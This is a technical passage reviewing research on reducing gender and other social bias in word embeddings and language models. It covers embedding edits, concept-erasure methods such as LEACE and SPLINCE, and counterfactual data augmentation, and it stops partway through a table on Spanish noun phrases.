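The best evidence in favour of editing comes from *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019). Bolukbasi had previously led the work on hard debiasing. The team trained a recurrent network to predict people's occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, using GloVe vectors that stayed fixed during training.

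They compared the original vectors with two edited sets. The first had ordinary hard debiasing. For the second, which they call strong debiasing, they removed the gender direction from every word in the vocabulary, including "he" and "she". The two words in an equalised pair then have the same vector, so the network gets the same input for "he" and "she". A fourth network used the original vectors but was given biographies without explicitly gendered words.

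The gap in the table is the average difference between women's and men's true positive rates across the 28 occupations. Zhu and colleagues squared the differences before averaging, so their figures are not comparable with these. The last column shows how often a separate classifier correctly predicted a person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Gap | Gender recovered |
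|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words removed from text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Compared with no debiasing, hard debiasing widened the gap by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Strong debiasing narrowed the gap by 24% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. It was as fair as removing the gendered words from the text, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because deleting words leaves broken sentences. Strong debiasing would also be easy to adopt, since the edited vectors can replace the originals without changing the network's design.

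Prost and colleagues explain that hard debiasing fails because it makes the gender signal in a text easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small gender components vary a lot, which obscures the clear signal from words like "she". Hard debiasing removes this noise by setting those components to zero, but it leaves the gendered words unchanged.

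This may be part of the answer, but it doesn't fit all of their results. The network's summary revealed gender only slightly more often after hard debiasing (88% against 86%), which seems a small change to widen the gap by almost a third. They also tried deleting the gender direction from every word without equalising the pairs. This should have removed the signal along with the noise, but the gap was 0.103, still wider than with no edit. Equalising alone, which replaced both words in each pair with their average, reduced the gap to 0.080. The improvement therefore seems to depend mainly on making "he" and "she" identical. Prost and colleagues give only one figure for each version and don't show how much the results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

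Strong debiasing did not remove all gender information either. A classifier still recovered gender for 66% of the biographies, compared with about 54% for always guessing the larger gender group.

An edit that suits a job classifier can be useless in a language model. If "he" and "she" have the same output vector, their scores are equal in every context, even after "Mary said that". If they share only an input vector, the model processes both pronouns identically. A job classifier doesn't need to distinguish them because it only has to predict an occupation, so its small loss of accuracy here isn't evidence that strong debiasing would leave a language model's perplexity unchanged.

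### What further training restores

Prost and colleagues kept their edited vectors fixed, but engineers who adapt a transformer to a task usually train all of its weights, including the embedding. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, a coreference system relearned much of its bias under similar conditions. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested whether this also happens in RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022). They edited its embedding with SentenceDebias, then trained the model either to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns or to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the biographies, they also varied the strength of the edit by multiplying what SentenceDebias subtracts by a number $\gamma$, which is normally 1. At the strongest setting, $\gamma = 50$, the edit reverses each gender component and makes it 49 times as large.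 The edits reduced the model's tendency to link occupations with a pronoun. But after further training, the pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same as without the edit, with a correlation of 0.96 at the strongest setting. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had originally used "he".

Steed and colleagues found that even training RoBERTa from random weights, so that it started with no stereotypes, had little effect on its biases. Its accuracy on occupations was lower than the ordinary model's (80.4% against 86.3%), but the two models' biases correlated at 0.93. The biographies alone were evidently enough to produce nearly the same pattern. In a regression across all the versions, a 10% rise in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. Reducing the original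 model's bias by as much as the edit had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Steed and colleagues call such early interventions "mostly futile" in the cases they studied.

The toxicity results are more mixed. Adding random noise to the embedding, or starting from random weights, modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay". Removing words for social groups from the task's training data helped only when the model had not been pre-trained. The pre-trained RoBERTa still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Pre-trained associations can therefore matter, even if editing the embedding does little to stop them.

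In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion about a different kind of intervention. They first trained RoBERTa on one task with an extra objective that reduced bias, such as a penalty for relying on words like "Muslim" when detecting hate speech. They then trained the model on a second task or dataset without that objective. The table compares this method with ordinary training, the same two stages without the bias objective, and training directly on the final task with a bias objective.

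The hate speech scores measure how far the false-alarm rate for sentences about particular groups differs from the overall rate. The data came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The coreference score is the difference in F1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. Lower scores are better throughout.

| First dataset, then final task | Ordinary training | Two stages, no bias objective | Two stages, bias objective first | Bias objective on final task |
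|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab, then the other half | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 | 4.82 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |
| Biographies, then coreference | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | not reported |

Some of the benefit clearly remained when both stages used data from the same source. When the sources differed, most of the improvement came from the additional training, not the bias objective. For Stormfront followed by Gab, the additional training alone accounted for 6.0 points of the 7.8-point improvement, and the remaining 1.8 are well within the variation between runs. In the one result for gender across tasks, the model ended up more biased than it would have been without the first stage.

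Debiasing succeeded more clearly with dialect. After ordinary training, a detector of abusive tweets wrongly flagged 21.2% of a collection of posts in African American English. The rate was 21.0% with an extra training stage that had no bias objective, and 18.8% when that stage included one. Applying a bias objective directly to the final task made the problem slightly worse.

Jin and colleagues also tested editing the embeddings directly, by setting the vectors of words for social groups to zero before the final training. On Gab, this reduced the false-alarm score from 20.01 to 11.95, about as much as the two-stage method did. But it also lowered F1 for hate speech from 49.6 to 43.8, whereas the two-stage method left F1 at 49.9. In the dialect test, zeroing the vectors of words that speakers of African American English often use raised the share of wrongly flagged posts from 21.2% to 37.6%.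 A severe enough edit can therefore survive further training, but in these tests the severe edit also did the most damage.

The two teams' findings are compatible because they debiased different parts of the model. Steed and colleagues changed word vectors and then let training change the whole network, while Jin and colleagues trained all of it to rely less on certain words, and some of that effect remained. Steed and colleagues take Jin and colleagues' earlier result as support for their view that later training can overwrite earlier bias. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, likewise found that models like BERT relearned social biases during further training, regardless of the debiasing method.

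Many people now adapt a language model just by writing a prompt, so no further training can undo an edit. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared the gender biases of Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models with and without prompts for coreference. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of biases was at least 0.94 for every model. They used the same sentences and measure both times, which favours a high correlation, and they did not edit the models. Still, the result makes it plausible that reducing bias in a model would also reduce bias in its answers.

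In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained three language models, rather than editing their embeddings, to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions about matters such as unpaid loans. In Llama-3.1, the difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.560 to 0.059, while perplexity barely changed, from 9.452 to 9.459.

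They then trained the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk, and the gender gap was smaller than before in 23 of 27 comparisons. Many of the improvements were slight, and one of Llama's gaps on the credit data grew from 0.130 to 0.240. The later training used LoRA, which leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This probably made the earlier change easier to preserve than in the experiments with RoBERTa.

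## Is a loss of quality unavoidable?

Some loss is unavoidable when an edit removes an association that helps to predict text, but this part of the loss is small. By a rough calculation, making "he" and "she" equally likely would have raised the perplexity of Lu and colleagues' model by less than half a point, while hard debiasing raised it by more than a thousand. Most edits reduce quality far more than necessary because they remove useful information along with the stereotype. Newer methods remove less useful information, but even they reduce accuracy a lot when the attribute being removed is closely related to the task.

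### The price of equal odds

Bordia and Bowman's argument that perplexity must rise as bias falls is correct for text that follows a stereotype, and the size of the rise is easy to work out. Suppose that after openings such as "The nurse said that", the next word is "she" in a share $p$ of cases and "he" in the rest. A model that has learned these shares has an average loss equal to their entropy, $H(p)$. A model that gives the two words equal odds has a loss of $\ln 2$. Equal odds therefore cost

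$$\ln 2 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

nats for each affected word. The table applies this to a model with a perplexity of 83.39, the figure for Lu and colleagues' model before any edit. The shares, and the assumption that 1% of words are affected, are only an illustration.

| Share of "she" in the text | Cost per affected word (nats) | Perplexity with 1% of words affected |
|---|---|---|
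| 50% | 0 | 83.39 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 83.41 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 83.50 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 83.70 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 83.92 |

Even if 10% of words were affected and one word in each pair accounted for 90% of the pair's uses, equal odds would raise perplexity only to about 86.5. Hard debiasing raised it to 1,128, an increase in loss of 2.6 nats per word. Giving two words equal odds can add at most $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, per word, which would double perplexity. Nearly all of the increase was therefore damage that fairness did not require.

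Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. Removing a model's association between nurses and women raises its perplexity on ordinary text, so part of any increase may come from the change the edit was meant to make. But on text where half the nurses are men, a model that still assigns "she" a 90% probability has a loss 0.511 nats higher per affected word than a model that assigns "she" and "he" equal probability.

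Giving "he" and "she" equal odds can even improve predictions on ordinary text if the model is more stereotyped than the text. If "she" is correct 70% of the time but the model gives it a 99% chance, the model's loss on these words is 1.39 nats, twice the loss with equal odds. Some of the bias in language models may be of this kind. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that 28 language models treated the genders fairly only 9% to 41% of the time on sentences without gender-related words. A strong preference for one gender probably doesn't help much with prediction when nothing in the sentence points to either.

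### Why edits take out too much

Giving "he" and "she" equal odds makes sense only where a text leaves someone's gender open. Elsewhere a model needs to get the gender right. For example, "The queen said that" calls for "she", and "pregnant" is good evidence of a person's gender. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, add that a chatbot should keep using the pronouns a user has asked for, and that a model needs gender to answer "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?" In German, Czech and Russian, many more words change with gender than in English. An edit that deletes gender from every vector removes this useful information along with the stereotypes.

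In principle, a perfect edit wouldn't have to remove much else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets out a limit using information theory. Let $X$ be the original vector, $A$ the attribute and $Z$ the edited vector. If $Z$ contains no information about $A$, then the information it can keep about $X$ is at most

$$I(Z;X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

which is the uncertainty about the vector that remains once the attribute is known. If every vector belongs clearly to one of two equally common genders, this is just one bit less than the total. Identifying one of 50,000 equally common words takes 15.6 bits, so a perfect edit could keep 14.6 of them.

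For some sets of vectors, no edit can reach this limit, and the limit doesn't measure how important the lost bit was. It also leaves out the mismatch between new vectors and old weights. Still, actual methods fall far short of it. In controlled tests, earlier methods either left much of the attribute detectable or destroyed all the other information.

The strongest guarantees are for linear erasure, which protects only against linear classifiers. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's score for a group's average vector is the average of its scores for the members. For the usual (convex) loss functions, its average loss on the members can't be lower than its loss at that average. So if all the groups have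 the same average, the classifier can't do better than giving every vector that average's score, which is a constant guess.

Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For two groups whose averages differ by $s$, it works out as

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}\,s$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the two averages differ in only one coordinate. An ordinary projection sets that coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess from the other coordinates, which contain no linear trace of gender. If the coordinate has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with one other coordinate, setting it to zero moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 1, while LEACE moves them by only 0.36.

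LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection (INLP). To erase part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 and still left some of it behind.

Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. For comparison, they deleted the same number of dimensions at random. They also tried an older method, SAL, which equalises the averages without accounting for correlations between coordinates. The table shows the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is for a model that uses only how common each token is.

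| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing a few random dimensions did almost no harm, so the damage depends on what the dimensions contain. A model that can't distinguish nouns from verbs will predict text badly. Gender matters to far fewer words, so erasing it should do much less harm, but Belrose and colleagues did not test this.

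The damage also depends on the method of removal. LEACE and SAL both hide part of speech from linear classifiers, but SAL increased LLaMA 7B's loss about two and a half times as much as LEACE did. Even LEACE did some needless damage. After the LEACE edit, Pythia 12B did worse than a model that ignores context, which the removal of grammatical information alone can't explain.

### Keeping the facts and dropping the stereotypes

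LEACE protects other information only in a general way, by keeping the edit small. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, protect something specific. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper), looks for the smallest edit $P$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

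Here $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between the vectors and the attribute to be erased, and $\Sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance with the target to be kept. The first condition prevents linear classifiers from detecting the attribute, and the second preserves the vectors' linear relationship with the target. Both can hold only if the two covariances have no direction in common. For example, if "male" and "professor" were the same direction, no projection could delete one and keep the other.

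SPLINCE was tested on the last hidden state of three Llama models, using prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score, because "nurse", for example, is female only by stereotype, while "waitress" is female by definition. The table shows the estimated effect of each score on the odds of "he" against "she", given as the factor by which the odds change when the score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means no effect.

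| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.20 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both edits removed the stereotype's effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more factual gender than LEACE in every model, but it didn't preserve the original amount. In the two Llama 2 models the factor rose by more than half, and in Llama 3 it fell by almost a third. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the vectors, because it puts the second condition ahead of keeping the edit small, and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

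They also proved that the second condition makes no difference if someone retrains the final linear layer afterward without a penalty on large weights. All edits that delete the same directions then lead to identical predictions, because the retrained layer can undo any other difference between them. The second condition is therefore most useful for language models, whose final layer usually stays unchanged.

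Limisiewicz and colleagues had the same goal but edited the weights of several layers in the upper half of Llama models. They used 219 stereotyped professions to find what to delete and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find what to keep. In theory, LEACE would leave factual gender intact if factual and stereotyped gender information occupied perpendicular directions and were independent given the vector. The researchers consider this unlikely in a real model, so their dual method compares how strongly each direction is related to fact and to stereotype to decide which directions to delete.

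The next table compares the dual method with a version that uses ordinary LEACE. Each effect is the change in the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", so it is on a different scale from the factors above.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 21.28 |
| | LEACE version | 0.118 | 0.171 | 23.81 |
| | Dual | 0.128 | 0.187 | 23.66 |
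| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 19.68 |
| | LEACE version | 0.098 | 0.159 | 19.67 |
| | Dual | 0.119 | 0.206 | 19.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | not reported |
| | LEACE version | 0.084 | 0.157 | not reported |
| | Dual | 0.140 | 0.209 | not reported |

The dual method removed 36% to 40% of the factual gender effect, although Limisiewicz and colleagues describe it as preserving factual gender. It kept more of that effect than the LEACE version did, mostly because it was a milder edit that also kept more of the stereotype. In Llama 3, the factual effect was 1.9 times the stereotype effect after the LEACE version and only 1.5 times after the dual method. The dual method was clearly better at separating the two effects only in Llama 2 13B.

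Perplexity rose by 1% in the 13B model and by 11% in the 7B model. The 11% increase is about 0.1 nats per token, far more than the 0.004 that equal odds added in the illustration above. The dual method also lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Separating fact from stereotype therefore seems possible, but neither method does it perfectly.

### Hiding gender from every classifier

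Linear erasure leaves patterns that a nonlinear classifier can still find. Suppose women's vectors are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear classifier can't separate them, but a nonlinear one can multiply the two coordinates, which gives 1 for women and −1 for men. Language models are nonlinear, so they could use patterns like this.

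Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the groups' whole distributions match. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection onto a chosen number of dimensions, the rank, that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are edited vectors from one group, $y$ and $y'$ are from the other, and $k$ measures the similarity of two vectors. With the kind of similarity they use, the result is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. A lower rank erases more of the attribute but also more of the other information in the vectors. The method works better when LEACE is applied first, as it was for the results below.

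On GloVe vectors, LEOPARD reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at telling female-leaning from male-leaning words from 100% to 51.8%, which is almost chance. The correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. This loss is larger than the tiny changes after hard debiasing, but hard debiasing left far more gender information in the vectors.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the attribute in many small steps. At each step, Obliviator trains a small network to make the vectors less dependent on the attribute while keeping them related to the original vectors. If labels for a particular task are available, the network can also learn to preserve what that task needs. They measure accuracy after every step to get a trade-off curve showing how much usefulness is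 left at each level of erasure.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler design. An encoder $e$ turns each vector $x$ into an edited version $z$, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the person's gender, $c$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - d(z_i,c_i)\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z,c)$$

where HSIC is a measure of dependence that, with a suitable choice of similarity function, is zero only if $z$ and $c$ are independent. Obliviator uses the same measure. Since the decoder is told the gender, $z$ has no need to contain it. Simai and colleagues proved that if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and $z$ is independent of gender, $z$ keeps as much information as the limit in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* allows.

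Researchers have tested all three methods on BERT's vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time. Saillenfest and Lemberger could predict gender from the unedited vectors with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | Gender accuracy after edit | Profession accuracy after edit |
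|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues, no profession labels | about 56% | about 74% |

LEOPARD lost 14.5 points of accuracy at rank 150, while the newest method seems to have lost only about 6 for similar protection. The comparison is approximate because the teams used different classifiers to detect gender. It still shows that much of the loss in earlier trade-off curves came from the methods themselves, and that a better method can reduce it.

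Linear erasure reduces quality less. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women's and men's true positive rates narrowed from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. A gap can remain because LEACE equalises the average vectors for women and men overall, but not within each profession, such as surgeons.

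Erasing more does not always make a classifier much fairer. At rank 350, LEOPARD narrowed the gap from 0.156 to 0.104 and lowered profession accuracy from 79.5% to 72.7%. At rank 250, accuracy fell by another 2.6 points and the gap did not narrow further. Complete erasure can narrow the gap more. In Akbari and colleagues' tests on BERT, Obliviator reduced it from 0.157 to 0.046.

These biography experiments don't show how the edits would affect a language model's perplexity. Each team trained a new classifier on the edited vectors, whereas the upper layers of a finished language model were trained on the original ones. Simai and colleagues did use their decoder to change the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B while it wrote text, but to reduce toxicity rather than gender bias. At a moderate setting, the toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 and perplexity rose by 11%, from 3.44 to 3.81.

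### What makes the trade-off steep

Perfect erasure is a stricter goal than equal accuracy for women and men. A classifier that predicted the occupation in every biography correctly would have no gap in true positive rates, but its predictions would still reveal something about gender because most nurses are women. A classifier using vectors that contain no information about gender cannot match that accuracy, so perfect erasure makes some loss unavoidable here.

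The size of this loss is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no task and two groups of equal size. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for a share $a$ of one group and a share $b$ of the other. Predictions that are independent of the group must include the same share of "yes" answers in both, so their accuracy can be at most

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

If the shares are equal, erasure needn't cost anything. If they are 80% and 20%, accuracy can't exceed 70%, however good the method is.

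Akbari and colleagues used tweets written in African American or Standard American English to test the effect of such imbalances. The task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones after erasing race, with dialect as a stand-in for race. In the 80% version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. They ran Obliviator without sentiment labels. The table shows sentiment accuracy once the method had reduced the accuracy of predicting race to 55%, along with the limit from the formula.

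| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss (points) | Limit for perfect erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.38% | 74.53% | 0.85 | 100% |
| 60% | 75.57% | 69.62% | 5.95 | 90% |
| 70% | 74.16% | 62.82% | 11.34 | 80% |
| 80% | 72.37% | 57.82% | 14.55 | 70% |

The loss was 17 times as large in the most uneven version as in the balanced one. The limit applies only if the test tweets have the same mix as the training tweets. Akbari and colleagues offer another explanation. They think an uneven sample gives a misleading estimate of how sentiment and race are related, which leads the method to remove too much. If the imbalance exists only in the sample, engineers can collect a more balanced sample, but if it exists in the population, no erasure method can avoid the loss.

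Holstege and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear erasure. They varied how strongly being a professor was linked to being male in the training biographies, then tested the classifier on biographies with no such link. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE increased as the link grew stronger, because LEACE deleted more of the information the classifier needed to recognise professors.

SPLINCE and the supervised version of Obliviator both require the user to specify what to preserve. With task labels, Obliviator could erase race from tweets with very little loss in predicting their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. Without them, the loss was greater. This approach is of limited use for a language model, which has to predict every word and so has no single task to protect.

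Most erasure methods also need labels for the attribute itself, which organisations may not have or be allowed to collect. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used users' descriptions of themselves on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. This reduced differences between groups in many of their tests, sometimes by more than erasure with explicit labels, but it could make the model less accurate at predicting which answers readers would find helpful.

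The trade-off also depends on the model that produced the vectors. Obliviator lost less profession accuracy with vectors from Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B than with those from BERT or GPT-2. When it used profession labels, it erased gender from DeepSeek's vectors almost completely, with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues think more capable models keep gender and profession more separate, and that a steep trade-off may reflect how a model learned to represent people, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". Simai and colleagues' method, which used no profession labels, kept profession accuracy at 76.3% on DeepSeek's vectors, with gender accuracy at about 57%.

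## Does changing the training data work better?

Changing the training data can reduce bias with far less damage than editing embeddings, if the model trains on the changed text from the start. However, carelessly swapping gendered words in Spanish can teach a model bad grammar. When researchers at DeepMind filtered out toxic text, their model got worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about women and ethnic minorities. Giving a finished model extra training on altered text takes less compute than training from scratch, but the results are mixed.

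### Why balanced text should do less harm

The argument for changing the data is that engineers then don't have to remove bias later. A model that learns from balanced text develops its vectors and layers together, which avoids the mismatch caused by editing the vectors after training. That would explain why counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) did so little harm to Lu and colleagues' language model.

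A short calculation supports the argument. Suppose a sentence $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of the original text, and $c(x)$ is the same sentence with its gendered words swapped. If every sentence gets a swapped copy, the share of $x$ in the new text is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x) + p(c(x))}{2}$$

"He is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" are then equally common. Each sentence's probability in the new text, $q(x)$, is also at least half its probability in the original, $p(x)$. So on the original text, a model that had learned the new text perfectly would have a loss per sentence at most $\ln 2$ (0.693 nats) higher than one that had learned the original perfectly. For 20-word sentences, that is at most 0.035 nats per word, which would raise a perplexity of 83.39 to about 86.3. Real models don't learn perfectly, so the increase can be larger, but balancing the text does not in itself require a large increase.

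### Which words to swap

Lu and colleagues use a dictionary of gendered pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" or "king" and "queen", to make copies of training examples with the gendered words swapped. Each copy keeps the correct answer of the original example. If "he" refers to "the doctor" in a coreference example, "she" refers to "the doctor" in the copy, so the system learns that gender doesn't affect the answer. A language model doesn't need labeled answers, so only the swapped text is added to its training data.

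Even in English, some swaps depend on grammar. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so the grammatical version of CDA uses part-of-speech tags to choose between "his" and "him".

Names are harder to handle. The grammatical version skips gendered words that refer to a named person, but Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that this can strengthen stereotypes. In their example, a text about Tom continues, "He is a successful and powerful executive". The copy added to the training data keeps "he", so the enlarged text links "he" with "executive" twice instead of once.

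Another solution is to replace names with placeholders. In an example from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), which also swaps the gendered words, "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". But real text is full of names, and *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) warns that their links with gender remain once the model is in use.

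Some swaps produce impossible sentences. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause". By the formula above, a model trained on naively swapped text would treat menopause as equally common in men and women. CDA can't distinguish stereotypes from facts, and Kaneko and colleagues gave this as the reason it harmed BERT.

The choice of word pairs can also cause problems. Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticise the pair "manager" and "manageress" because it treats "manager" as a male word, although it now applies to anyone. Words like "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no male counterpart, and a list of pairs leaves out non-binary people.

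Many other attributes don't come in pairs. There are more than two religions, and a dialect differs from standard English in grammar as well as words. For race, Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest swapping names associated with different groups, but they expect suitable pairs to be hard to find.

### Swapping names as well

Hall Maudslay and colleagues treat first names as gendered words. They took the 2,500 most common names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. Without matching for frequency, "James" could be swapped with the much rarer "Sybil", which would then appear mostly in contexts typical of men. Matching for gender specificity avoids swaps such as "Taylor" with "John". Because "Taylor" is a name for both men and women, some text about men would still be about men after that swap.

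They also stopped duplicating the text, because CDA makes almost every word occur an even number of times, which is unnatural. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, swaps the gendered words in about half of the documents, chosen at random.

The table shows WEAT effect sizes for two stereotypes in word2vec vectors trained on Gigaword, a collection of news articles, and on Wikipedia. An effect size of 0 means no measured bias. Hard debiasing here removes two gender directions, and in the last row it also equalises the paired names.

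| Treatment | Gigaword: maths and art | Gigaword: science and arts | Wikipedia: maths and art | Wikipedia: science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA, naive swap | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDA, grammatical swap | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Substitution with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Hard debiasing | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Hard debiasing with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

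Ordinary CDA had almost no effect on Wikipedia and increased one of the biases there. Swapping names helped a lot, but hard debiasing did at least as well overall by this measure.

Substitution with names reduced indirect bias more than hard debiasing with names did. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated Gonen and Goldberg's test of whether strongly gendered words still form two clusters. After substitution, the match between the clusters and the words' original leanings fell by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia, compared with only 11% and 1% after hard debiasing. Still, a classifier could recover the original leaning of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia after substitution.

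The vectors also remained useful. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell by no more than 0.006 with any form of CDA or substitution. The methods differed most clearly on legitimate gender analogies, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". The original vectors had error rates of 9.3% on Gigaword and 8.7% on Wikipedia. The best version of hard debiasing raised these to 27.1% and 18.8%, while changing the text left them the same or slightly lower. This supports changing the data, although the experiment tested standalone word vectors and not a language model.

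### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, "the German engineer is very skilled" is "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" for a man and "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" for a woman. Four of the six words change, so swapping only the noun makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wrote a program that parses a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change, and gives them new endings. For the third step, it finds the most probable set of grammatical tags $m$:

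$$\Pr(m \mid T) \propto \prod_{(i,j) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j)$$

Here $T$ lists the pairs of words with a direct grammatical link, such as a noun and its adjective. The score $\psi$ is high when their tags agree, and $\phi_i$ is higher when word $i$ is left unchanged, so the program makes only the changes needed.

On sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the method identified about 74% of the other words that needed a new gender in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It does especially poorly on phrases like "un ingeniero y escritor" ("an engineer and writer"), because it can't detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

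Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. Their method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The table gives the log-probabilities of three versions of "the good engineer" in Spanish.

| Phrase | Original text | Naive swap | Full method |
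|---|---|---|---|
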